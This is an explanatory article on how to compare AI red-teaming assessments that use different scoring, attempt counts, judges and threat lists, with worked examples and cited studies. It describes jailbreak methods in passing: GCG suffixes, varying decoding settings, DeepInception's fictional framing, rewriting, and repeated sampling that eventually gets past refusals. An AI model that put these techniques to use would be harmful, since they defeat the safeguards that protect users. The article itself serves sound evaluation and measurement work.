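# Comparing AI security assessments that use different report formats, scores and threat lists

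## What a comparison of two assessments claims

A security assessment of an AI system is a round of testing in which people or programs try to make the system misbehave, together with a report of the results. Testers might try a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. Or they might try a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in an email or web page that the system reads while doing a job for someone else. Practitioners call this work red teaming. It began mainly as a way to find examples of bad behaviour, and a single working attack is still worth knowing about, no matter how often attacks succeed overall. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025) that people increasingly use red teaming to produce numbers, which they then cite to argue that one system is safer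 than another or that a fix worked.

Comparing two assessments of the same system requires some care, because they are often different tests. The evaluator (the person or organisation that runs or compares assessments) may have changed the attacks, the scoring method or the list of threats since the last assessment. If the score then changes, the score alone doesn't show whether the system has changed too.

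### A customer-service agent in March and September

In an invented example, a company runs a customer-service agent built on a language model. In March an evaluator sends the agent each attack prompt once and counts the attack as a success if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase, such as "I can't help with that". The prompts cover six categories of threat. In September the evaluator sends each prompt ten times and has a language model read the replies and decide which attacks worked. The September prompts drop two of the March categories and add four new ones, for a total of eight.

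| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per prompt | 1 | 10 |
| Who or what decides success | List of refusal phrases | Language model |
| Threat categories | 6 | 8, of which 4 shared with March |
| Reported result | Attack success rate of 12% | 7.4 out of 10 |

A reader can't tell from the figures 7.4 and 12% alone whether the agent became safer. To compare them, the reader first needs to know how the 7.4 was calculated, including whether ten is the best or worst possible score.

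The 12% is an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attacks that succeeded. It is the usual measure in this field. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found it in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. A report must specify whether the share is of attack goals or of individual attempts, because the two can differ widely. In tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, an automated attacker got 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of the attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, or about 78%.

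The *judge* is the person or tool used to decide whether an attack succeeded. It can be a human, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained to flag harmful text, or a language model with grading instructions. Wan and colleagues counted classifiers in 39 of the papers they reviewed, language-model judges in 35, phrase matching in 14 and human annotators in 13, often in combination.

A *threat catalogue* is the list of attack types or risk categories that an assessment sets out to test. *Normalisation* means any rule that converts raw results to a common scale, and the 7.4 must come from some such rule. A published score can combine several evaluations. For example, the index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five, four of them public and one Artificial Analysis' own. The *report schema* is the set of fields in which the evaluator records results,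 and the values each field may take. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a schema for AI evaluations in general. If the March schema has a field for the ASR but none for the number of attempts, a reader in September can't tell from the report that the number of attempts went from one to ten.

### What can move the number

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a result such as the 12% depends on five things: the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about what attackers want and can do) and the sampling (which tests the evaluator draws and how many). Changing any of the last four can move the number even if the model stays the same. Between March and September the evaluator changed the attack procedure, the scoring rule and the range of threats. The new threat categories needed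 new prompts, so the sample changed too.

These effects can be large. After the run that gave 9.26%, Anthropic reports a second run with the same models and the same 40 scenarios, but a stronger attacker. Gray Swan, the company that built the attacker, had trained the new version for longer and on more varied attacks. The ASR for Fable 5.1 rose to 56.87%. The ASR for Claude Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, so it went from looking more robust than Fable 5.1 to looking much weaker.

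Scoring can also change the result. In a check of its own scoring, *X-AgentRed*, a 2026 paper that tests personal AI agents, reports a harmful-outcome rate for GPT-5.6 Sol of 46.0% with one language-model judge and 23.6% with another, over the same scenarios. The threat list matters too. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues in which plain harmful prompts, with no jailbreak added, succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time depending on the model, and 80% or more of the time in some categories, such as adult content. Adding or dropping such a category will change the average even if the system stays the same.

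### Descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims

Chouldechova and colleagues use an imagined clinical trial to examine what someone claims when they compare two ASRs. Doctors randomly assign patients to a new treatment or the standard one. After three years, 65% of the patients on the new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of those on the standard one.

The claim that more patients survived in the treatment group is *descriptive*. It concerns only these patients, and nobody can dispute it. The claim that the treatment would also raise survival among patients outside the trial is *inferential*. It treats the 65% and 40% as estimates of survival rates in the wider population, which the doctors never observed. Statisticians call the quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate an *estimand*. The claim that the new treatment is better is *evaluative*. It needs a further argument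 that three-year survival is the right measure, because the treatment might have awful side effects or cost more than most patients can pay.

For the customer-service agent, "the judge counted 12% of the March attacks as successes" is descriptive, "attacks of this kind succeed about 12% of the time" is inferential, and "the agent is safer than it was" is evaluative. A reader who sees a lower number in a later report tends to go straight from the descriptive claim to the evaluative one.

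The inferential step alone can require a lot of data. Kaur takes a disclosure for Anthropic's older model Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% would require about 3,679 prompts for each of the two models. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, would reveal that improvement less than a quarter of the time. Fewer prompts are needed when harm is more common. At a rate of 8%, half of the eight test sets that Kaur examined were large enough to detect a halving. Differences are therefore easier to detect at a rate like the agent's 12%, provided the report gives the number of prompts.

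More data does not fix a comparison of two different quantities. Suppose the doctors had compared *two*-year survival under the new treatment with *three*-year survival under the standard one. Everybody who is alive after three years was also alive after two, so the comparison favors the new treatment regardless of how well it works. A bigger trial would only measure the wrong difference more precisely. No competent medical study would do this, but Chouldechova and colleagues find that similar comparisons are common in red teaming. Comparing one attempt per prompt in March with ten in September is probably one of them.

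### Two conditions for a meaningful comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two ASRs. *Conceptual coherence* requires the two estimands to be comparable, and *measurement validity* requires each ASR to be a valid measurement of its own estimand. They present the two conditions as jointly sufficient, and the first as also necessary.

To make this precise they write down what an ASR is supposed to estimate. In the simplest case, with one attempt per goal, the estimand is

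α = Pr[ s(L(P), P) = 1 ], with P drawn from 𝒟.

Here P is a harmful request, 𝒟 is the range of such requests the evaluator cares about, weighted by how much each should count, and L(P) is the system's reply. The function s is the true standard of success, equal to 1 if the reply is behaviour the evaluator wants to rule out and 0 otherwise. A full threat model also fixes the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows about the system.

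No evaluator has direct access to s or to all of 𝒟, so a judge stands in for s and a finite list of prompts stands in for 𝒟. The ASR is the share of prompts on that list for which the judge records a success. The first condition therefore concerns whether a difference between α in March and α in September would mean anything, and the second concerns the judge and the list of prompts.

An assessment's prompts can be poor stand-ins for the behavior it is meant to measure. Chu and colleagues reported jailbreak success above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a category called Political Activities, and took this as evidence that the models break OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts in that category with the policy and found that answering one would clearly violate it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Many of the prompts asked whether the model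 *could* help with a campaign, and it is hard to see how answering "yes" breaks a rule against campaigning. The judges that score the replies can also be poor measures, especially when they make more mistakes on one system's replies than on another's.

Accurate measurement also doesn't make a comparison useful if the estimand is poorly chosen. In an example from the same paper, undesirable behaviour is defined as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". A simple word search would measure that perfectly, but the comparison would be worthless as evidence about safety.

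Repeating the March test in September would often have helped, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that repeating a procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. The developer may have since trained the newer version on the test prompts, perhaps unknowingly, in which case the score improves for a reason that has little to do with safety. Repetition is also unnecessary because one definition sometimes calls for different tests. An evaluator measuring how often a system produces toxic speech in Canada needs English and French prompts, scored in ways that suit each language, under a single definition of toxic speech. The differences between the March and September methods are therefore a reason for suspicion, but they don't rule out a comparison by themselves.

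*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, argued more bluntly that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper's conditions are more useful to someone who already has two reports to compare. Kaur accepts the criticism of ASR comparisons but rejects the conclusion some people draw from it, that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. In Kaur's view, a test supports some claims and not others, and the evaluator's job is to work out which.

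### What a "change in behaviour" may refer to

If both conditions hold and the agent really does behave differently in September, the cause could be a change to the model, its configuration or the safeguards around it. The *model* is the trained weights. The *configuration* is the settings under which the model runs, such as its temperature (how random its replies are) and its system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation). The *safeguards* include measures such as separate classifiers that block a request or pass it to a different model.

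Commercial products can use the same model weights with different safeguards or system prompts. Anthropic, for example, offers the same weights under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. It also tested how Fable 5.1 responds to plainly harmful requests when the extra safeguards used in production are absent. With no system prompt, 94.67% of the responses were harmless, compared with 99.53% with the system prompt from the claude.ai website.

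Opus 5, the previous release, scored 96.34% without a system prompt, slightly better than the newer model, and 98.54% on claude.ai, slightly worse than the newer model. Whether the new release is an improvement on this test therefore depends on the configuration. Likewise, the company with the customer-service agent could have made its agent behave better by rewriting the system prompt in June, without any change to the model. That rewrite would not have improved other products built on the same model.

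Evaluators can also get the configuration wrong without noticing. Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards, meaning without reasoning before the answer, had used thinking because a default setting in Anthropic's interface had changed. Anyone who compared those figures with a true no-thinking run would have seen a difference and might well have attributed it to the model.

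Safeguards make it even harder to attribute results to a particular model. In the coding test with the older attacker, Anthropic also turned on probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions, and the ASR for Fable 5.1 fell from 9.26% to 2.05% without any change to the model's weights. Even the 9.26% mostly reflects a different model, because a safety classifier had been diverting requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which produced 95% of the valid responses. Attacks on those diverted requests succeeded 9.77% of the time, while none succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

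A customer can reasonably use the figure for the whole arrangement, including the fallback, to judge whether the product is safe to use. But a developer checking whether the latest round of training helped needs a figure for the model alone, because the 9.26% mostly reflects Opus 4.8.

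## Converting reports to a shared format: Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards

The company with the customer-service agent has two reports in different layouts, and an obvious first step in comparing them is to put both in the same layout. Batzner and colleagues built Every Eval Ever for this kind of job. It consists of a report schema, programs that convert existing results into it, and a public repository that accepts converted records from anyone. In May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results from 31 different formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

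The older language model LLaMA 65B shows why a common format helps. It had two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The scores differed because each came from a different *harness*, the software that puts the questions to a model and scores the answers. HELM produced the higher score and lm-eval-harness the lower one, but readers learned this only later, from a blog post. Every Eval Ever records both scores, each with the name of its harness, and its maintainers don't rule on which is correct.

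### What a record contains

Each record describes one run of an evaluation on one model. It starts with who published the result, whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard, and whether the tester was the model's developer or an outside party. It then gives the model's name and whether the tester accessed it through a provider's online service or ran it with software on their own machines. The access method can matter a lot because the same weights may give different outputs from different providers. Another block lists the generation settings, such as temperature, maximum reply length and number of samples.

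The results have one entry per metric. Besides the score and its uncertainty, an entry can include the metric's range and a field called `lower_is_better`. This field shows whether higher or lower scores are better, since a score of 0.31 would be good on a measure of toxic output but poor on a coding test. It would have clarified this for the agent's 7.4, but it wouldn't have shown how the evaluator derived that score from many verdicts.

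Finally, a record can point to a second file with one line for each test item. Each line holds the prompt, the model's output and the score. For an agent, it can hold the whole exchange, including the tools the agent used.

A record must name its source, harness, model and result, but the generation settings and item-level file are optional. Batzner and colleagues made them optional because a stricter standard would have excluded existing results that lack them. A record can therefore pass the automatic checks and still be of little use for comparing the March and September assessments.

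### One result through a converter

Suppose the evaluator had run the agent's March test in lm-eval-harness and saved the 12% there under the invented name `attack_success`. The converter would carry the main items across like this:

| In the lm-eval-harness file | In the Every Eval Ever record |
|---|---|
| `attack_success,none`: 0.12 | Metric `attack_success`, score 0.12 |
| `attack_success_stderr,none` | Standard error of that score |
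| `higher_is_better`: false | `lower_is_better`: true |
| Model type and a string of model arguments | Model name, and the platform or software that ran it |
| Temperature and token limit for the task | Generation settings |
| Date and harness version | Time of the evaluation and version of the harness |

The converter splits the first key at the comma, because the harness puts a comma before the name of any output filter. It reverses the value of the direction field, because the two schemas define it in opposite ways. It looks up the metric's lowest and highest possible scores in a table of known metrics, and would leave them blank for a custom metric like this one.

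All of this depends on what the evaluator entered. Some red-teamers consider a successful attack a good result. If one of them had set `higher_is_better` to true, the converted record would have made the less secure system look better.

The March judge was a list of refusal phrases, which would be in the evaluator's own scoring code. The mapping that Batzner and colleagues describe has no step for copying that list. The new record would therefore include an ASR of 12% with its standard error, date and harness version, but readers couldn't tell from it how the evaluator decided which attacks worked.

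### Repairs and losses

Conversion works well for making model names consistent. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation harness, may store a model as `openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini`. If the log also contains the dated version, the converter can file the result under `openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`, so two reports on the same version use the same name.

A shared format can also stop people from mixing up units. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error on the text. Some scripts take N to be the number of words, and others the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. For the model Llama-2-7B, the same L gives a perplexity of 8.79 per word and 5.47 per token. Every Eval Ever stores the two figures under separate names so that nobody compares them by accident, but it doesn't convert one into the other.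 Security reports need to separate attack success rates per goal from those per attempt in the same way.

A shared file structure also lets evaluators compare results item by item. Batzner and colleagues re-ran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared their results with the official ones. On the Entity-Matching benchmark, both runs had 1,000 examples with the same ID numbers, but not one prompt was the same. A change in pandas, a library for handling tables, had altered the order of the rows before HELM drew its sample. Anyone matching the two sets by ID would have compared answers to different questions. Every Eval Ever revealed the mismatch because it matches items by a hash, a code computed from the text of the prompt and its reference answer. An evaluator could use the same check on two security assessments that supposedly share a set of attack prompts.

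A converter can't add information that nobody recorded. If the September log lists the judge only as "GPT-4", converting the log won't show which version did the grading. The Inspect converter keeps the judge's name and grading instructions if the log includes them. Similarly, a converter can't recover a system prompt that the operator changed in June, or the number of attempts behind each verdict, if these weren't recorded.

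Even a recorded number of attempts can be wrong. The official HELM run of WikiFact, a test of factual recall, was set to produce five outputs per prompt, but its files contain only one, while the re-run has five. About 92% of the item scores agreed, and Batzner and colleagues think the rest differ mostly because the test samples its answers at random. If an item has a probability p of success on each run, two runs agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.2 that is 68%, so a different verdict on a single prompt is weak evidence that the model has changed.

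Sometimes the converted records show that something went wrong but not why. In the official results for one reasoning test, every output from the model Pythia-6.9B was empty and scored zero, while the re-run gave real answers and scored some points. The researchers had to go back to HELM's own files to find the cause. Each official reply began with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop, so it cut the reply to nothing before scoring it.

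Conversion can also lose information. When a model writes free text, the lm-eval-harness converter stores only the first response to each item. If the September evaluator had logged ten attempts as ten responses to one prompt, and the seventh had worked, the new record could mark the attack as successful but contain only a refusal from the first attempt. The HELM converter bases its item-level scores on matches with a reference answer. Attack prompts usually have no reference answer, so the converter would probably omit a judge's verdicts. Anyone who may want to rescore the outputs later will therefore need the original logs. A shared field for the type of attack also doesn't resolve differences in where two threat catalogues set the boundaries between types.

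### How much public reports leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined how often reports lack important details. It presents a website, also called Evaluation Cards, that shows each published score together with what is missing from its documentation. Reuel and colleagues drew up the list of things to look for from a review of 52 papers, and refined the site through interviews with people who run or use evaluations. They then applied it to results from Every Eval Ever, combined with automatically written descriptions of the benchmarks. In June 2026 the collection held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It covers AI evaluations in general, and most of the findings are not specific to security tests.

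| What the audit measured | Result | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Results lacking at least one basic setting | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Basic settings present in outside parties' reports | 16.6% on average | 180 model–benchmark pairs that both an outside party and the developer reported |
| Basic settings present in developers' reports | 0.0% on average | The same 180 pairs |
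| Completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% (median) | 635 benchmarks, with 28 fields each |
| Pairs with a report from only one party | 98.2% | 49,865 model–benchmark pairs |
| Scores that differ by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric |

The basic settings are the temperature and the maximum length of a reply. For tests of agents, they also include the agent's plan and the limits on its run, neither of which appeared in any of the agent results. A report could meet these modest requirements and still omit the judge, the system prompt and the number of attempts.

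Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to the public record. That is probably right for many of them, but a setting can also count as missing because a paper reports it in an appendix and whoever copied the score didn't include it. About 71% of the runs in Every Eval Ever came through alphaXiv, a site built around research papers, so this could have happened often. The developers' 0.0% may partly reflect how contributors collected the scores.

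The median completeness of 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields, needs even more careful interpretation because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the collection. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% on completeness and the others scored 11%. Since two thirds of all the benchmarks lacked a description, the median benchmark almost certainly did too. A benchmark could have a long and careful paper and still score 11%, so the figure is better evidence of how much documentation has reached the collection than of how much exists.

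The last two rows of the table are percentages of different totals. If 98.2% of the pairs have a report from only one party, about 900 pairs have reports from several. In 7.2% of those, or roughly 65 pairs, at least one metric differed by more than the threshold. The 51.9% is 94 of the 181 groups in which different organisations had scored the same metric and a direct comparison was possible, so it doesn't mean that other organisations fail to reproduce half of all AI results.

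Some of those 94 disagreements may be due to chance, because the same threshold applies to every test regardless of sample size. Suppose attacks on the customer-service agent truly succeed 12% of the time, and two testers each draw 100 prompts at random. Even if they test the same agent with the same method, their results will differ by more than five percentage points nearly a quarter of the time.

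Other disagreements may come from how names are matched. Reuel and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on the benchmark MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may well have tested different models. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their matching can confuse benchmarks with ambiguous names, which would make scores look more inconsistent than they are. It can also split one benchmark into two, which would make outside checks look rarer than they are.

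Batzner and colleagues don't say how many of these results concern security, and none of the 25 most common benchmarks in their repository is a security test. The closest are two versions of RewardBench, with 2,404 runs between them, which include a safety score among several others. Those 25 benchmarks account for only about a quarter of the results, so the rest may include security tests. Reuel and colleagues have a category for safety benchmarks, where reports from the developer alone made up only 0.8%, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of agents. That is encouraging, but safety is a broader category than security, and a company that commissions a red-team assessment of its own product may never publish it. The audit is a good reason to check a security report for missing settings, but it doesn't measure how often such reports lack them.

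### Attempts without a verdict

Some attempts in a security test can't be scored as successes or failures. The call to the model may time out, the provider may block the reply before the judge sees it, or the model may answer with an image that the judge can't read. A report schema that offers only pass and fail can't record these *unscoreable attempts* correctly.

Every Eval Ever requires a score and a true-or-false mark in each item-level record. Evaluators can also note refusals, timeouts and failed calls in an optional error field. This grouping is awkward for a security test, because a refusal is a good result that means the attack failed, while a timeout doesn't show whether the attack would have worked.

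When an item has no numeric score, the lm-eval-harness converter gives it a score of 0.0 and marks it as incorrect. For a metric like `attack_success`, where 1 means that the attack worked, this records every unscored attempt as a failed attack. If the evaluator had scored the agent's resistance instead, with 1 for a successful defence, the same rule would record those attempts as successful attacks. The headline figure would not change, because the converter copies it from the harness's own totals, but anyone who recalculated it from the item-level records could get a different result.

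Consider a test with 100 attempts, of which 20 succeeded, 50 failed and 30 were unscoreable. The ASR is 20% of all attempts, or 28.6% of the 70 that got a verdict. The 20% is right only if all 30 unscoreable attempts failed. The 28.6% is right only if they succeeded exactly as often as the others, which is hard to believe if the provider was blocking replies because of what they contained. Without such assumptions, all that the counts establish is

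S/N ≤ true share ≤ (S + U)/N,

where S is the number of successes, U the number of unscoreable attempts and N the total. Here the true share lies somewhere between 20% and 50%, even if the judge made no mistakes on the other 70.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, assessed ten tools for automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a system to find its weaknesses. They found that one of them, PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for red-teaming AI systems, silently recorded attempts as failed attacks when the judge couldn't evaluate them. They also cite a public bug report that describes the same problem. They believe most such tools do this, but they report confirming it only in PyRIT.

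Noumi and colleagues also work out what this does to the judge. Let η be the probability that the judge records a success when an attack really worked, and φ the probability that it does so when the attack failed. The ratio Λ = η/φ measures how strongly a recorded success suggests a real one. Now let u₁ be the share of successful attacks that are unscoreable, and u₀ the same share for failed attacks. If the tool files all of these under failure, η shrinks to η(1 − u₁) and φ to φ(1 − u₀), which gives a new ratio of

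Λ̃ = Λ × (1 − u₁)/(1 − u₀).

When u₁ is larger than u₀, a recorded success is weaker evidence than it seemed. The formula describes the judge and doesn't give the error in the ASR. If the judge makes no other mistakes, the recorded ASR is the true ASR multiplied by (1 − u₁), so it is too low whenever any successful attack goes unscored, whatever u₀ is.

Suppose that in the test above 40 attacks really worked and 60 failed, and that 20 of the successes and 10 of the failures were unscoreable. Then u₁ is 1/2 and u₀ is 1/6. The tool would report an ASR of 20% when the true rate is 40%. The factor in the formula is 0.6, so a judge's Λ of 3 would drop to 1.8. Noumi and colleagues use 3 as an illustrative value for simple phrase matching.

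Noumi and colleagues expect u₁ to be larger than u₀ because providers tend to block, and models tend to hedge, when an attack is starting to work. If so, the missing verdicts are concentrated among the most serious cases. This is plausible, but they don't measure it, and u₁ could instead be smaller, because a filter might mostly stop crude attacks that the model would have refused anyway. If all 30 unscoreable attempts were like that, the true share would be 20%, and leaving them out would exaggerate the danger.

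How to score a blocked attack also depends on whether the evaluator is assessing the whole product, in which case the attack failed, or the model alone, in which case the attack can't be scored.

As a remedy, Noumi and colleagues propose a third verdict, "unscoreable". An attempt gets this verdict if the call fails, the provider blocks it or the judge can't read that kind of output. Attempts that pass a cheap first judge go to a second one, and they too are unscoreable if the second judge abstains or gives a different answer when someone rewords its instructions. Every Eval Ever could include the share of unscoreable attempts without a new schema, because a record can hold several metrics.

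Without that third number, a comparison can get the direction of change wrong. Suppose the test above was the March round, and in September the evaluator fixes the connection problems and gets 24 successes and only 2 unscoreable attempts out of 100. The ASR rises from 20% to 24% if it is calculated over all attempts, but falls from 28.6% to 24.5% if it is calculated over scored attempts only. The true share in September is between 24% and 26%, which is within the March range of 20% to 50%, so we can't tell from these counts whether the agent got better or worse.

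## One attempt against many: two jailbreak methods compared on unequal counts

It is easy to leave the number of attempts out of a report, and doing so can make a comparison worthless. In the invented example, the evaluator tried each prompt once in March and ten times in September. A published comparison of two jailbreak methods was much more uneven, with one response per prompt for one method and 392 for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed it and ran new experiments to find out how much the unequal counts mattered.

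### 392 responses against one

In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation. It leaves the harmful prompt unchanged and varies the *decoding configuration*, the settings that control how a model picks each next token, such as its temperature. They compared their method with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an existing attack that adds a string of characters to the prompt and improves it over many steps. On Llama 2 13B Chat they reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

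For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 steps on each prompt and then generated a single response with the final string. For Generation Exploitation, they used 49 decoding configurations and sampled eight responses from each, for a total of 392 responses per prompt. A scoring model selected the most promising of the 392, and the judge, a trained classifier, evaluated that response.

The 0.31 is therefore a *one-shot rate*, the share of goals met when each goal gets a single attempt. The 0.89 is roughly a *best-of-K rate*, the share of goals met when at least one of K attempts succeeds, with K = 392. The match is inexact because the scoring model could pass over a response that the judge would have counted as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues had the judge rule on every response in their own runs and found that the scoring step lowers the rate only modestly.

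Both figures are shares of prompts and both are called the "attack success rate" (ASR), so a reader has to look for the difference in the description of the experiment, which often doesn't give it. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that papers frequently define the ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code.

More specific labels can also be ambiguous. Some papers use "Top-1" for a best-of-K rate, while the paper on the GPTFuzzer jailbreak uses it for the ASR of the single prompt template that works best overall. Suppose one template works on half of the prompts and another works on the other half. A paper could then report "Top-1" as either 100%, the best-of-2 rate, or 50%, the rate for the best single template.

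### How attempts add up

Suppose each attempt at a certain prompt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

For p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 0.98, so an evaluator who samples 392 responses will almost certainly record at least one success even if the model refuses the request 99 times out of 100. If all prompts were equally easy, a success probability of 0.56% per response would have been enough to produce the reported 0.89.

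This shows that the two figures estimate different quantities and so fail the condition of conceptual coherence, not that Generation Exploitation is worse than GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test. GCG produces 500 strings on the way to its final one, so an evaluator could try 392 of them on each prompt and count the prompt as broken if any worked.

Giving attacks the same limit on attempts can reverse their ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two other attacks on the model Vicuna 7B. DeepInception wraps a harmful request in layers of science fiction, and a rewriting attack keeps rephrasing the request. With one response for DeepInception and up to 25 for rewriting, rewriting led by 64% to 32%. With at most five responses for each, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%.

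The number of responses may not explain that whole swing. To limit rewriting to five responses, Nguyen and colleagues also cut its parallel searches from five to one, which changes the wordings it tries. They used only 50 prompts and didn't repeat the full experiment. They also point out that attacks with equal numbers of responses can use different amounts of computation, because some need many extra calls to other models or heavy computation, as GCG does.

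### What repetition does without a jailbreak

Huang and colleagues presented their results as evidence that models are more vulnerable under some decoding configurations than others. Chouldechova and colleagues wanted to know how much of the effect came from the configurations and how much from the number of tries. They used the same 100 prompts and the same 49 configurations, but sampled 49 responses to each prompt under each configuration, so that they could calculate a one-shot rate and a best-of-49 rate for each configuration. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, because the original study had stopped at 1.0.

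On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 in almost every configuration, departing from it only at the highest temperatures. But the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, and also when the other settings let the model choose from a wider range of tokens. Most of the apparent benefit of these configurations therefore came from combining varied output with many attempts.

The results for individual prompts explain how the best-of-49 rate can rise while the one-shot rate stays flat. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given try, but more of the prompts that had practically never worked now worked occasionally. For example, a test might have two prompts. In one configuration, the first prompt succeeds 40% of the time and the second never does. In another, both succeed 20% of the time. The one-shot rate is 20% in each case, but the best-of-49 rate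 is 50% in the first configuration and almost 100% in the second.

The one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature for the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat. So the decoding configuration can affect the rate on its own, by an amount that depends on the model.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating a plain prompt. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods using a best-of-K rate with K around 50, but had tried each plain prompt only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of those 160 plain prompts from Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0, and the best-of-50 rate was 0.83. In the original study, the best jailbreak had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others below 0.6.

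The two studies used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most responses. A temperature of 2.0 is also extreme, and an attacker who can reach the model only through a finished product often can't change the temperature.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at a more ordinary setting. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. Their language-model judge recorded no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it recorded a success for 50% of the requests. One of the researchers informally checked the responses and put the figure at about 42%.

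### Why a headline rate can't be converted

An evaluator can't calculate the best-of-K rate by putting a headline one-shot rate into the formula, because the formula applies to one prompt at a time and the headline rate is an average over many. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best-of-K rate depends on how the success probabilities are spread across the prompts, which can't be determined from the average.

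Here are three invented systems with the same one-shot rate:

| How the prompts behave | One-shot | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 2% of the time | 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% |
| 10% of prompts succeed 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| 2% of prompts always succeed, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A persistent attacker would get 63.6% of what they wanted from the first system and 2% from the third. The 2% alone is not enough to distinguish these systems.

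Real systems lie somewhere between the extremes. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five kinds of malicious task, such as sending a login code to a stranger. The average ASR was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attack had had the same 57% chance on each attempt, practically all of them would have worked within 25 attempts. The 20% failure rate after 25 attempts must have come from attacks that rarely or never worked on this agent.

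Schaeffer and colleagues found the same kind of spread when they examined earlier jailbreak results on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank by a constant factor with each new try, as the formula predicts. For most models, this chance, averaged over all prompts, fell much more slowly because a few prompts were very resistant. Llama 3 8B had no such group of resistant prompts, so its best-of-K rate rose faster than those of the other models.

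Because the spread varies, which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on the number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One randomly changes the letters and capitals in a prompt, and the other uses a trained model to write a suffix for it. The trained attack did better with one attempt, but by 15 attempts the random one did better. An evaluator who reported results at only one of these counts would have misled readers about which attack is more dangerous.

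### The same agent, one attempt in March and ten in September

The same thing can happen when an evaluator tests one system twice. The agent had a one-shot rate of 12% in March. Setting aside the new judge and prompts for now, what best-of-10 rate should we expect in September if the agent hasn't changed?

If A is the one-shot rate and B the best-of-K rate on the same prompts, and the attempts are independent, then

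A ≤ B ≤ 1 − (1 − A)^K.

The lower limit holds because extra attempts can't undo a success. B reaches the upper limit when all prompts are equally easy. If some are easier than others, B is lower because many of the attempts go to prompts that have already succeeded. For A = 12% and K = 10, the limits are 12% and 72.1%, so an unchanged agent could produce a September figure six times as high as the March one.

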